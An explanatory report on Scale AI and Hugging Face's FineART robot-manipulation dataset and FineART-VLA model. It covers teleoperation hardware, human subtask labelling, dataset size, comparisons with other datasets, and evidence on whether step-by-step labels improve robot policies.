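# FineART and FineART-VLA: Scale AI's open robotics dataset and model

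## What was released, and what do the terms mean?

FineART is an open dataset of recordings in which people operate a two-armed robot to perform tabletop tasks. Annotators divided every recording into short steps and described each step in words. FineART-VLA is a robot control model trained on those recordings. Scale AI, an American data-labelling company, and the LeRobot team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, released both in autumn 2026 as a joint project. FineART is short for "Fine-Grained Annotated Robotic Trajectory". A trajectory is the recorded path of a robot's movements.

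### The release and the people behind it

*FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026), a paper posted in September 2026, describes the recordings, the model and 3,400 trials on real robots. Scale AI's announcement, a blog post also titled *FineART* (Choghari, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 29 October. It linked to the dataset, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a neural network), the training code and the paper.

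The whole release is on Hugging Face's site. The dataset contains 40,543 recordings totalling 1,718 hours. Hugging Face's *lerobot/FineART* lists its licence as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt the material, including commercially, if they credit the source. The model weights are under the same LeRobot account, and the training code is part of the LeRobot software.

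The paper has eleven authors. Eight work at Scale AI: Jade Choghari, Mansi Agarwal, Yusuf Umut Ciftci (also affiliated with the University of Southern California and Stanford), Aseem Doriwala, Catherine Weaver, Kai Yang, Jackson Lee and Pragna Mannam. Pepijn Kooijmans and Thomas Wolf work at Hugging Face, and the paper lists no numbered affiliation for Mouli Sivapurapu. The two teams are also connected through Choghari, who helped build LeRobot while at Hugging Face.

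Scale AI, founded in San Francisco in 2016, built its business on labelling data for other companies' AI systems. In Scale AI's *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026), chief executive Francis deSouza says the company now sells AI applications to large businesses and governments alongside its work for AI laboratories. DeSouza took over in July 2026, a year after founder Alexandr Wang left for Meta (Dina, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, 2026). Meta has owned 49% of Scale AI since 2025.

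LeRobot is Hugging Face's open-source library for robot learning. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) describe it in *LeRobot* as a single package for controlling the motors, recording and storing demonstrations, training a model and running it on the robot, work that used to need several incompatible tools. By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in its format, so a dataset released in that format reaches people who already have the software to open it.

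### How robots learn from demonstrations

Traditionally, engineers wrote an explicit description of the arm's geometry, the physics of contact and the layout of the workspace, and the robot used it to plan its movements. This works in a controlled setting such as a factory line. Cadene and colleagues point out that varied, messy settings are hard to describe accurately. A crumpled towel, for example, can lie in more shapes than anyone could list.

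Imitation learning replaces the description with examples. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) describes it as a kind of programming in which the user shows the robot what to do instead of writing code for the behaviour. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries things out and receives a numerical reward for doing well. Someone has to define that reward, and the robot must be able to fail many times without breaking anything.

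A person usually shows a robot a task by *teleoperation*, which means controlling the robot directly. FineART's operators moved a pair of leader arms by hand while a matching pair of follower arms copied the motion and cameras filmed the table. Software reads the joint positions of the leader arms and sends them to the follower arms. Once a model has learned the task, it sends commands to the follower arms in the operator's place, and the leader arms are no longer needed.

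The equipment has become cheap, and the main expense is now human time. Cadene and colleagues price a pair of the simplest arms that LeRobot supports at about €550, and the two-armed ALOHA design, which FineART's robot is based on, at about €21,000. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) reports that large collections take numerous operators months of work. One person would need about 215 eight-hour days to record FineART's 1,718 hours without a pause, and labelling the recordings would take more time.

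An *episode* is a recording of one attempt at a task, from start to finish. It contains the video, the robot's joint positions at each moment and the movements the operator commanded. A *subtask* is one step within an episode, such as "pick up the plate". Each subtask has a start time, an end time and a description.

The model that learns from episodes is a *policy*: it takes in what the robot observes and chooses the robot's next movement. The simplest way to train one is behavioural cloning. The training program picks a moment from a recording, gives the policy the images and joint positions from that moment, and compares the policy's proposed movement with what the operator did. Then it adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the two come closer, and repeats this for an enormous number of moments. In notation, the policy learns a conditional distribution

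$$p(a \mid s),$$

the probability of each movement *a* given the situation *s*. It needs a distribution because people do the same thing in different ways. If half the operators reach around a cup from the left and half from the right, a policy that learned the average of their movements would drive the gripper straight into the cup. Recent policies therefore borrow methods from image generation, which can represent several good answers without blending them.

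Cadene and colleagues report that ACT, a popular small policy of this kind, can work well after as few as 50 demonstrations. But ACT learns a single task and needs retraining whenever the conditions change. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is meant to be more general. It takes camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements, so one network can perform many tasks depending on the instruction. Developers build most VLAs from a network that has already learned to connect pictures with text, hoping that the robot will recognize objects it has never handled, such as a saucer. FineART-VLA is a VLA that can also output a description of its next subtask before the robot moves.

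VLAs usually learn in stages. *Pretraining* is the long, general stage on broad data, *mid-training* uses a large but more focused dataset, and *fine-tuning* is the short last stage on a particular robot or task. Choghari and colleagues made FineART-VLA by mid-training π0.5, a pretrained VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, on FineART for 300,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. For the tests on a second robot, they fine-tuned it for another 5,000 steps on between 10 and 250 episodes for each of five tasks. FineART is meant for mid-training, and its value lies in how much it improves a model that somebody else has already pretrained and that a user may still want to adapt.

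The second robot matters because a policy learns movements for one particular body. Researchers call that body, including its arms, cameras and layout, an *embodiment*. FineART's robot has two arms that face each other across a table. The other robot in the tests, called YAM, has two arms that both face the back of the table. Joint positions that bring the first robot's gripper to a plate may not bring YAM's gripper there. Knowledge of the order of steps, such as putting the plate on the tray before putting the bread on the plate, could still carry over.

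A *rollout* is one trial of a finished policy on the real robot. Choghari and colleagues generally ran 25 for each task and fixed the starting positions of the objects beforehand, so that every model faced the same arrangements. They report the success rate, which is the share of rollouts that complete the task, and the progress rate, which is the average share of the task's stages completed. For example, they divide putting a cup on a shelf into four equally weighted stages (approach, grasp, move, place). A robot that picks up the cup and then stops scores 50% for progress and zero for success. With 25 rollouts, each one changes the success rate by four percentage points, so a small gap between two models may reflect only one or two rollouts.

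### One instruction for a whole episode

Most open robot recordings come with a single instruction for the whole episode. In an example from the announcement by Choghari and colleagues, a recording is labeled only "unpack the box", though a person would naturally divide the job into cutting the box open with a box cutter, unfolding the flaps, and taking out the contents.

Describing a whole episode with one sentence causes little trouble when the episode is short. According to figures that Choghari and colleagues compiled, episodes in BridgeData V2, a widely used collection from a single-armed robot, average 7.6 seconds. "Put the spoon in the pot" describes nearly everything that can happen in that time. The average FineART episode lasts 152.5 seconds, or about 4,600 video frames at 30 frames a second, and under the usual practice every frame would have the same sentence as its label.

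During training, the policy is given the same instruction, "unpack the box", with a slicing movement, then a folding movement, then a lift. Because the instruction does not indicate which movement is correct, the policy has to infer from the images how far the task has progressed. Often it can, since a sealed box looks different from an open one, but this is harder when two stages look alike or when the evidence of earlier steps is out of the camera's view. Choghari and colleagues argue that policies that go straight from instruction to movement have no way to track their progress through a task lasting several minutes.

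Training a policy only on whole-task labels causes a second problem, which concerns language more than memory. The robot training data never pairs the phrase "unfold the flaps" with the movement that unfolds them. If the robot gets stuck halfway and a user tells it to unfold the flaps, the policy can interpret the instruction only through its earlier training on pictures and text.

Small errors also compound over long tasks. In the box task, for example, a flap left closed blocks every later step. FineART's episodes average about 13 subtasks. If a robot completes each subtask 95% of the time, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a miss, it will finish the whole task in 0.95¹³, or about 51%, of its attempts. At 90% per subtask, the figure falls to 25%. Real robots sometimes recover, so these estimates may be too low. They may also be too high, because a policy that has made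 a mistake often faces a scene no operator recorded and has no example to copy.

Before FineART, some developers dealt with this by adding a separate planning model that used the scene to give the policy one step at a time. Others generated descriptions of the steps while the robot was running. Some datasets already had subtask labels, but none of the earlier two-armed datasets that Choghari and colleagues compare had labels for all of its recorded hours. Choghari and colleagues have people label the steps in every recording, and they train one model both to name the next step and to carry it out.

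The argument for doing so is based on three results in the paper's abstract. Training on subtask labels raised success from 32% to 100% on a test in which a spatial word in the instruction determined the correct target. It also raised success from 16% to 76% on a long task that the model had not been trained on as a whole, with a person supplying each step as the robot worked. On a new robot, FineART-VLA matched a version without FineART mid-training while using a tenth of the fine-tuning data.

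All three are the developers' own measurements. The first two each come from one task with 25 rollouts per model, and the success counts were 8 against 25 and 4 against 19. Luck is unlikely to explain gaps that wide, but the tests are narrow, covering only placing a donut in the correct one of three bins and laying out a breakfast. The comparison on the new robot is broader, with 125 rollouts per model across five tasks. But one model had FineART's recordings and labels and the other had neither, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the labels rather than from 1,718 more hours of demonstrations.

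## How was the FineART data collected and labelled?

All of FineART comes from one model of robot. Operators recorded the episodes, a second team divided them into subtasks and described each one, and a third team checked a sample of the labels.

### The robot and its cameras

The operators used the Stationary AI, Trossen Robotics' kit for collecting robot training data. It has two leader arms, two follower arms, four cameras and a frame that holds them in place around a table. The product page, *Aloha Stationary AI Robotic Machine Learning Kit*, gives a price of $23,995.95 without the table.

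In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) describe building ALOHA, the design behind this kit, from off-the-shelf arms and 3D-printed parts for under $20,000. ALOHA copies joint angles from the leader arms to the follower arms. Another method is to track the operator's hand with a virtual-reality controller and calculate the joint angles that put the gripper in the same place. Zhao and colleagues found that this calculation often failed near poses in which an arm briefly loses the ability to move in some direction, and fine work often requires such poses. The weight of the leader arms also keeps operators from moving too fast and dampens small tremors.

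Zhao and colleagues train their policies to imitate the joint positions of the leader arms rather than the follower arms, because the difference between the two contains information about force. When an operator squeezes a cup, the follower's fingers stop when they touch it, but the operator can keep closing the leader's grip, and the follower's motor pushes harder as the gap between the two positions grows. The follower's position alone would not show how hard the fingers pressed. For each video frame, FineART has 14 numbers for the joint positions and 14 for the commanded movement, covering six joints and a gripper on each of the two arms.

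The grippers come from a later version of the design, ALOHA 2, and can handle a 1 kg payload. *ALOHA 2* (Aldaco, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) replaced the original scissor mechanism with grippers that slide on a low-friction rail. This cut the force an operator needs to open the leader gripper from 14.68 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5 kg bag, to 0.84 newtons. It also roughly doubled the follower's grip strength. Operators still tire, and Aldaco and colleagues advise a break at least every ten minutes.

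The robot's control loop runs 50 times a second, and the follower arms can receive a new target each time. The system logs the joints 300 times a second and the cameras record 30 frames a second, so there are ten joint readings for each video frame.

One camera films the whole table from above. A second films from a low angle, which gives a better view of contact between an object and the surface beneath it. The other two sit on the robot's wrists and show the grippers and whatever they are holding. Choghari and colleagues recorded the video at 1280 × 720 pixels and released it publicly at 640 × 360. Each frame is one moment recorded by all four cameras, so FineART's 185.5 million frames contain about 742 million images.

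Trossen Robotics promotes the fixed frame as a way to keep the arms, cameras and workspace identical between sessions, so that a policy doesn't have to learn to handle accidental differences. The drawback is that the recordings all show the same robot from similar angles. The company also recommends a maple-coloured tabletop because developers of popular models typically used one, and warns that customers with a black or white table may need more demonstrations.

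### Three separate teams

Choghari and colleagues separated the three teams to keep the operators' bias out of the labels. Operators know what they were trying to do, so one who reached for the blue cup and caught the red one might still write "pick up the blue cup", or might count a clumsy attempt as a success. An annotator who has only the recording must describe what it shows, and the policy will learn from the same images. Auditors who did not write the labels also have less reason to defend them.

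The paper's acknowledgements fit this account, since they name different people as running data collection and data annotation, though they do not name the auditors separately. Even with these roles separated, annotators who follow the same instructions may all make the same mistake, and a person watching a video can miss something the operator felt, such as whether a plug went all the way in.

The annotators worked without help from a vision-language model, a network that can describe images and video. This made labelling slower. Hugging Face's *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* (2026) notes that even a 30-second episode has 900 frames, that someone has to find every boundary between steps, and that two annotators don't always agree. The article introduces a tool that labels episodes automatically for about $1.20 in computing costs per 100 half-minute episodes from one camera.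 At that rate, labelling all of FineART would cost about $2,500.

The automatic labels are much less reliable. Hugging Face tested the tool on 100 episodes that people had divided into 743 segments. The tool scored 0.197 on segment F1, a measure of how well two sets of segments match, where 1 is a perfect match. Even when a segment matched a human one, the two descriptions agreed only 61% of the time. A policy trained on these labels would often connect a movement with the description of the step before or after it.

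Two people who divided the same episode would not match perfectly. Neither Hugging Face nor Choghari and colleagues report how closely annotators agree, so readers cannot tell how consistent the human labels are. Choghari and colleagues write that their process ensures accurate, complete and consistent annotations, but they publish no error rate and do not say how large a sample the auditors checked.

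They call the sample "statistically significant", but that phrase does not specify its size. The sample size an audit needs depends on how small an error rate the auditors want to rule out. For example, if they had checked 300 random subtask labels and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the labels were wrong, though 1% of FineART's labels is more than 5,300.

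Some task labels also seem to have needed fixing. Choghari and colleagues list the dataset as the "task-label-repaired release" in their training settings, but they do not explain what was wrong with the labels, how many they changed, or whether the auditors found the problem.

Because the data are public, outsiders could supply some of the missing figures. A second group could label 100 random episodes, about 4.2 hours of video and 1,300 subtasks, and compare its boundaries and descriptions with the published ones. Checking whether the quality varies between operators would be harder, because Choghari and colleagues mention no operator IDs or recording times for FineART. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released anonymous operator IDs and recording times for ABC-130K, another two-armed dataset, in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*.

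### What a label contains

Every episode has labels at two levels. The upper one, which Choghari and colleagues call the demonstration label, contains a written summary of the whole episode and notes on how well the operator performed the task and whether the attempt succeeded. They don't report how many attempts failed.

The lower level consists of subtask labels, which annotators wrote in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. As a result, the 533,913 subtasks have 110,299 different descriptions. These are often specific about which object the robot handles. Colour appears in 81.1% of object mentions, and position in 14.8%.

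Each subtask starts when the previous one ends, so every frame belongs to exactly one subtask. The following timeline is an invented example, with steps loosely based on the breakfast task from the developers' tests.

| Start (s) | End (s) | Subtask label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 10.2 | pick up the white plate |
| 10.2 | 19.0 | place the white plate on the tray |
| 19.0 | 26.4 | pick up the slice of bread |
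| 26.4 | 34.8 | place the bread on the left side of the plate |
| 34.8 | 42.0 | pick up the pink donut |
| 42.0 | 51.0 | place the pink donut next to the bread |
| 51.0 | 66.0 | straighten the tray with both arms |
| 66.0 | 73.5 | pick up the blue donut |
| 73.5 | 84.0 | place the blue donut behind the pink donut |

The demonstration label for this episode might be "put the plate on the tray and arrange the bread and both donuts on it", with a note that the attempt succeeded. A training program can also look up the active subtask for any frame, such as placing the bread at 30 seconds.

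Under the no-gaps rule, the annotator has to make some choices. If the operator pauses for two seconds at the 26-second mark, the annotator has to assign the pause to either the picking or the placing. If one arm straightens the tray while the other reaches for the blue donut, a single label has to cover both movements. And if the pink donut slips from the gripper and the operator grabs it again, the annotator can mark the second grasp as a separate step or include it in "pick up the pink donut".

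Annotators also need a rule for where one step ends and the next begins. Hugging Face's automatic tool starts a new step when the robot grasps or releases an object, when an object reaches a new location, or when a lid opens or closes. Under that rule, "place the bread" ends when the gripper lets go. An annotator might instead wait until the arm has moved clear of the plate. Choghari and colleagues don't publish the rule their annotators followed. An average episode has about 12 boundaries, so if each were half a second off, only about 4% of the frames would have the wrong label. But those would be the frames in which the robot switches steps, and a policy has to learn when to switch.

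### Size and composition

The main figures are consistent with one another. At 30 frames a second, 1,718 hours comes to about 185.5 million frames, and 533,913 subtasks across 40,543 episodes average 13.17 per episode.

A few long recordings pull the averages above the medians. The median episode lasts about two minutes and the average is 152.5 seconds, but some episodes run for more than ten minutes. The median subtask lasts 8.6 seconds, and the average is about 11.6 seconds if subtasks fill every episode from start to finish.

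Choghari and colleagues report that the 151 tasks range in size from a few dozen episodes to tens of thousands, whereas an even split would give each task about 270. A task with 10,000 episodes would make up about a quarter of the dataset. A typical hour of FineART is therefore less varied than the number of tasks suggests, and a user who draws frames at random will mostly see the largest tasks.

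Choghari and colleagues also divide the hours among seven kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Hours | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sorting and organizing | 753.5 | 43.9% |
| Pick-and-place | 572.7 | 33.3% |
| Textiles | 126.0 | 7.3% |
| Tools and assembly | 111.9 | 6.5% |
| Cables and other flexible lines | 59.4 | 3.5% |
| Alignment | 50.8 | 3.0% |
| Insertion | 43.7 | 2.5% |

The first two make up the common core, with 1,326.2 hours (77.2% of the total). The other five make up what the developers call the long tail, with 391.8 hours (22.8%).

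These shares depend on how one counts. Choghari and colleagues based the seven kinds on a list of 31 leading verbs, but a verb is only a rough guide to difficulty, since one can "put" a sock in a basket or a plug in a socket. For a later experiment, they selected the core by task label and got 106 of the 151 tasks and 71.0% of the usable frames, down from 77.2%. They had first removed idle stretches, but those make up only about 3.1% of all frames, too few to explain the drop. By this count, the long tail is about 29% of the data.

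The core is deliberately large. Choghari and colleagues argue that a policy has to see a basic movement many times to learn it reliably, and the basic movements recur inside the harder tasks. Folding a towel begins with grasping an edge, and plugging in a cable begins with picking it up. A policy that often misses the grasp will often fail to reach the insertion step, however many examples of insertion it has seen.

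The tail is there because grasping and releasing aren't enough. A towel or a cable can take an almost unlimited number of shapes, and changes shape while the robot handles it. Insertion leaves little room for error, and success depends on how the parts push against each other. Human demonstrations are especially useful here because they include the operator's corrections. The original ALOHA arms were accurate only to between 5 and 8 millimetres, yet Zhao and colleagues report that operators could use them to insert a memory module into a computer's motherboard. They did this by watching the parts and adjusting as they went.

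Choghari and colleagues expect practice on the core to carry over to the tail, and they expect the model to learn finer, contact-guided movements from the tail that the core lacks. They do not explain the exact proportions, and they did not compare different mixtures. But they trained one model without the tail, and its overall success rate was lower.

### How the objects varied, and how the developers counted them

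A policy trained with a cup always in the same place can learn to reach for that place without using the images. To prevent this, Choghari and colleagues gave each operator a new set of objects for a task after every five episodes. The operators also moved and turned the objects before each episode, so no arrangement was repeated. If they followed this rule throughout, the 40,543 episodes would have required about 8,100 sets, though the same cup could appear in many of them. The paper does not include a count of the physical objects.

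It instead has a count of 657 object classes, derived from the text of the subtask labels. A rule-based program corrected the spelling and picked out the noun phrases. It then took the main noun of each phrase, changed it to the singular and counted it as a class. In "pick up the small red mugs", for example, the class would be "mug", and the program would store "small" and "red" separately as descriptions of size and colour. When the main noun was too general, the program also kept the noun before it, so "chess piece" did not become "piece". It discarded phrases that don't refer to objects, such as pronouns, measurements, and names for regions of the table or parts of the robot.

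The count therefore reflects both the variety of the objects and how specifically annotators named them, as Choghari and colleagues acknowledge. Word choice matters too, because under the paper's rules an object that one annotator calls a "cup" and another calls a "mug" would produce two classes, while twenty different mugs would produce only one. Some classes are not objects. The program counted "form", for example, because an annotator had written "to form a loop". Still, the labels show a broad range of everyday things, including food, clothing, tools, electronics, toiletries, stationery and toys.

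## Is FineART the largest open dataset with step-by-step labels?

FineART has slightly more hours of recordings with subtask labels than any other dataset in its developers' comparison. ABC-130K is second, with 166 fewer labelled hours, but it has more labelled episodes and almost certainly more labelled subtasks. The comparison leaves out some large datasets, including AgiBot World, which comes from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot and probably has more labelled hours than FineART.

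Choghari and colleagues call FineART the largest subtask-annotated "robot dataset" in one part of their paper and the largest subtask-annotated "manipulation dataset" in another. The second claim is broader because some manipulation data come from people using handheld grippers, without a robot.

### The developers' comparison

These are the main entries in the table that Choghari and colleagues use to support the claim:

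| Dataset | Episodes | Hours | Hours with subtask labels | Average episode (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open X-Embodiment | over 1 million | not reported | 0 | not reported |
| DROID | 76,000 | 350 | 0 | 16.6 |
| BridgeData V2 | 60,096 | 127 | 0 | 7.6 |
| RH20T | 110,000 | 1,111 | 0 | 36.4 |
| MolmoAct2 (two-armed) | 34,500 | 720 | 0 | 75.1 |
| ABC-130K | 134,806 | 3,553 | 1,552 | 94.9 |
| FineART | 40,543 | 1,718 | 1,718 | 152.5 |

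The older datasets are useful for other things. Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from dozens of robot platforms, which helps developers train one model for many robots. Allshire and colleagues find it hard to use because the quality varies widely and the descriptions of tasks and movements are unreliable. DROID shows one type of arm, the Franka, in hundreds of real-world scenes. BridgeData V2 uses a cheaper arm, the WidowX, and like DROID consists largely of single-step pick-and-place tasks. RH20T adds force and sound recordings, which can register contact that a camera misses.

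MolmoAct2's data, from the American research institute Ai2, are more like FineART. They cover 28 tasks on a pair of YAM arms, in episodes that average over a minute, but have no subtask labels.

A zero in the table means the original dataset came without step-by-step labels, but other researchers have since labelled parts of these datasets. In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) released step-by-step descriptions for 9,723 episodes from DROID, 4,958 from BridgeData V2 and 1,387 from RH20T.

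### ABC-130K

ABC-130K came out in June 2026, three months before the FineART paper. Its developers work at the University of California, Berkeley, MIT, Amazon, Carnegie Mellon and a company called XDOF. They recorded 195 tasks on paired YAM arms, including folding paper planes and taking credit cards out of wallets. Subtask labels cover 1,552 of the dataset's 3,553 hours, or 44%.

FineART therefore has about 11% more labelled hours than XDOF's dataset, but fewer labelled episodes. FineART has 40,543, while *ABC-130k*, the XDOF dataset's page on Hugging Face, lists 43,090. That page counts 130,822 episodes in total, slightly fewer than the paper, so the two sources may describe slightly different versions.

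Neither source gives the number of labelled subtasks in ABC-130K, but it can be estimated from their length. Choghari and colleagues measured a median of 3.5 seconds. If the average is about 1.35 times the median, as it is in FineART, it would be 4.7 seconds, and the 1,552 labelled hours would contain about 1.2 million subtasks, more than twice FineART's 533,913. ABC-130K would have more subtasks than FineART as long as the average was less than about 10.5 seconds. These figures assume that the labels leave no gaps, but by this estimate ABC-130K would still have more even if gaps took up half the time. An exact count could be made from the label files.

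Choghari and colleagues emphasize that all of FineART's hours are labelled. Full labelling is convenient for users, but it has little bearing on size, because deleting the unlabelled episodes from ABC-130K would also leave a fully labelled dataset, with 1,552 hours.

The labelled part of ABC-130K is also somewhat uneven, with folding T-shirts accounting for about 269 hours, or 17% of the labelled time. FineART is uneven too, as sorting and pick-and-place make up 77.2% of its hours.

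### What the labels say

The two datasets differ much more in their language than in their size. Choghari and colleagues ran the same text-analysis program on both sets of labels and found the following:

| Measure | FineART | ABC-130K |
|---|---:|---:|
| Object mentions with a colour word | 81.1% | under 0.01% |
| Object mentions with a position word | 14.8% | 0.80% |
| Distinct subtask descriptions | 110,299 | 7,977 |
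| Distinct phrases for objects | 23,589 | 534 |
| Two objects of the same class told apart | 81.4% | 44.0% |
| Median subtask length | 8.6 s | 3.5 s |

ABC-130K's labels contain more words for shape and condition, such as "folded" and "crumpled", largely because many of its tasks involve cloth and other soft materials. Its labels can also be vague about objects. About 95% of the object mentions in ABC-130K that the program could not categorize were generic terms such as "personal item" or "product".

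Some of these gaps reflect how the annotators wrote more than what was recorded. Fewer than one in 10,000 object mentions in ABC-130K includes a colour, though the objects themselves had colours. One of Allshire and colleagues' tests was sorting green and yellow bricks into matching bins. Most likely, ABC-130K's annotators used a small, standard vocabulary, while FineART's wrote freely.

When annotators write descriptions in their own words, the same movement can be described in many ways. If they mention the mug's colour and position, "pick up the mug" can become 24 descriptions with eight colours and three positions, or 48 if they alternate between "pick up" and "grab". FineART has about 14 times as many distinct descriptions as ABC-130K, but its robot doesn't necessarily perform 14 times as many different actions.

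The extra words can still help a policy, for example by specifying "the blue mug" when there are two mugs on the table. The most informative language figure in the comparison is therefore 81.4% against 44.0%, because it covers only cases in which the annotator had something to distinguish. FineART's labels also leave the target ambiguous in 18.6% of these cases.

FineART's labels divide recordings into longer steps than ABC-130K's, with a median subtask about 2.5 times as long. Arm speeds are similar in the two datasets, so slower operators don't explain the difference. Choghari and colleagues attribute it to the kinds of steps labelled. FineART's subtasks more often combine several movements, as in "stack" or "remove", while many of ABC-130K's are single actions such as "grab" or "pass". FineART has about five labels per minute of recording overall. I estimate that the labelled part of ABC-130K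 has more than twice as many per minute.

### Datasets missing from the comparison

AgiBot World is the most important omission. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (AgiBot-World-Contributors, 2025) reports more than a million trajectories across 217 tasks. Allshire and colleagues describe the dataset as 3,000 hours of recordings from a two-armed robot that costs $30,000.

AgiBot World's labels are structured similarly to FineART's. According to *Flex-π* (2026), a paper about a robot model trained partly on this data, each AgiBot World episode records a whole task, and the language labels describe the separate actions within it. The model's developers took up to 285 episodes from each of 100 tasks, about 500 hours in all, and cut every episode at the labelled boundaries between actions. If the rest of the dataset has the same kind of labels, AgiBot World has about 1.7 times as many labelled hours as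 FineART.

It may also have about twice as many labelled steps. A million trajectories in 3,000 hours would average 11 seconds each, but the whole-task episodes in the *Flex-π* sample average more than a minute, so the trajectories are probably individual actions rather than whole tasks.

Choghari and colleagues write that ABC-130K is the only earlier dataset from a single type of robot with timestamped subtask text. AgiBot World seems to be a counterexample, unless its different grippers and hands count as separate types of robot. The two datasets may also differ in who wrote the labels. AgiBot-World-Contributors write that people verify the data during collection, but that doesn't establish whether people or software wrote the descriptions.

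AgiBot is also releasing a successor, AgiBot World 2026, in five phases. It describes the first phase as hundreds of hours with step-by-step labels, mostly from commercial and service settings. The training data for *UniWAM* (2026), another robot model, included about 891 hours of AgiBot World 2026. For a later phase, AgiBot reports a first batch of 98,159 labelled subtasks, with a label showing whether the robot completed each one. FineART has completion labels only for whole episodes. These releases are smaller than FineART so far, and their licence forbids commercial use.

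Several other datasets come with subtask labels, including RoboCOIN and Galaxea's data, according to *PDRVLA* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). *UniWAM* was trained on about 1,088 hours of data from RoboCOIN, a dataset of two-armed robots, which is well below FineART's total. Choghari and colleagues cite the paper introducing Galaxea's Open-World Dataset, but they leave the dataset out of their table and consider it smaller than FineART.

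The *WorldEngine Bimanual Dataset for Post-training* has 45,933 labelled episodes of YAM arms, about 5,400 more than FineART. But its episodes are short and total only about 923 hours. Users must request access and may not use the dataset commercially, whereas the licences for FineART and ABC-130K allow commercial use.

Hu and colleagues' FineVLA-Data has even more labelled episodes (47,159) but only 220,606 steps. The team selected all of these episodes from 972,247 in ten existing open datasets, by grouping similar ones and choosing representatives from each group. An AI model drafted the descriptions, and people corrected them against the video.

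YUBI, from Japan's AI Robot Association and Toyota, is by far the largest collection. *YUBI* (Ohkawa, Arima and colleagues, 2026) reports 54,560 hours, nearly 32 times FineART's total, and 25.5 million pairings of video, language and movement. Collection ran around the clock for six months, with 363 people working at 44 desks. They wore a gripper on each hand and pressed a foot pedal to mark where one action ended and the next began.

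No robot was used in these recordings, so YUBI has no joint positions or motor commands. It does record the path of each gripper, which a robot with the same gripper can follow. Ohkawa and colleagues trained a policy on the data and ran it on three kinds of two-armed robot. YUBI therefore contradicts the claim that FineART is the largest labelled set of "manipulation" data, but not the claim that it is the largest labelled "robot dataset".

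| Dataset | Recorded with | Labelled episodes | Labelled hours | Labelled steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FineART | two-armed robot | 40,543 | 1,718 | 533,913 |
| ABC-130K | two-armed robot | 43,090 | 1,552 | about 1.2 million (estimate) |
| AgiBot World | two-armed robot | – | up to 3,000 | about 1 million (estimate) |
| RoboCOIN | two-armed robots | – | up to 1,088 | – |
| WorldEngine | two-armed robot | 45,933 | up to 923 | – |
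| FineVLA-Data | various robots | 47,159 | – | 220,606 |
| YUBI | handheld grippers | up to 5.56 million | up to 54,560 | up to 25.5 million |

Software can produce even larger totals. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write all of its subtask labels. In October 2026, after the FineART paper appeared, Wang and colleagues reused existing subtask labels where they could and had an AI model label the rest, mostly from one frame per second. Their dataset covers 20,101 hours of real, simulated and handheld recordings, nearly 12 times FineART's total. Such labels are cheap but can be poor. The step boundaries set by Hugging Face's automatic tool, for example, were a poor match for those set by human annotators.

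The safest claim is therefore that FineART has the most labelled hours of the datasets in the developers' table. It does not have the most labelled episodes, and almost certainly not the most labelled steps. It could still have the most hours of robot recordings with human-written labels, but only if software wrote many of AgiBot World's labels or if those labels cover much less of the data than the *Flex-π* sample suggests.

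### Do detailed labels help?

A dataset's size matters less if its detailed labels do little for the policies trained on them. Hu and colleagues tested whether detailed labels help, using descriptions that go well beyond naming the next step. The descriptions cover ten aspects of a recording, including which arm moves, how it approaches the object, where it makes contact and how it recovers from mistakes. The average instruction grew from 9.3 words to 96.8.

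They trained policies on seven mixtures of short and detailed instructions, from all short to all detailed, and repeated the comparison with two model designs and two sets of recordings. In simulation, policies trained only on detailed instructions beat those trained only on short ones by 1.4 to 8.1 percentage points. Combining both kinds did better still, and the best mixtures had between one and two short instructions for every detailed one. On the larger set of recordings, the best mixture raised the success rate from 71.8% to 86.8% on the easier version of the test and from 71.4% to 82.5% on the harder one.

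On a real two-armed robot, an equal mixture scored 62.7 out of 100, compared with 49.9 for short instructions alone. The largest gains were in following instructions about pose (23 points), colour (18) and direction of approach (18). The colour result is encouraging for FineART because its labels often mention colour.

But these policies also differed in the recordings they were trained on. In the larger set, 86,662 recordings had short instructions and 5,872 had detailed ones. Hu and colleagues had picked those 5,872 for quality and variety, so a policy trained on more detailed instructions was also trained on better-chosen recordings. None of the seven mixtures paired the same 5,872 recordings with their original short instructions, which would have separated the two effects. The comparison still shows that a small set of carefully chosen and described recordings can produce a better policy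 than a set almost 15 times its size.

FineART's labels instead give a policy one short step at a time. Allshire and colleagues ran a small test of that approach with ABC-130K's labels. Their policy for folding T-shirts sometimes flattened a shirt it had already folded, apparently because a folded shirt can look like a crumpled one. They trained a separate small model to recognize the current step and pass a description of it to the policy.

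Each trial began with a half-folded shirt. The policy made this mistake in 5 of 10 trials without the step descriptions and in none of the 10 trials with them, although it ran out of time in one of those 10 after missing a grasp. If the descriptions had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The evidence is therefore suggestive, but it comes from only 20 trials of one task.

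## How does FineART-VLA get from an instruction to a movement?

FineART-VLA writes its next subtask in words and then generates the movements for it. This design comes from π0.5, a model Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2025, which Choghari and colleagues trained further to make FineART-VLA.

### The starting point

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) built the model π0.5 so that a wheeled robot with two arms could tidy homes that were not in the training data. They had only about 400 hours of recordings from such robots, so they added data from other robot arms, captioned pictures, questions about images, and labels for the steps of longer tasks. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from these other sources. With the finished model, the robot could clean a kitchen or bedroom in an unfamiliar home, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes.

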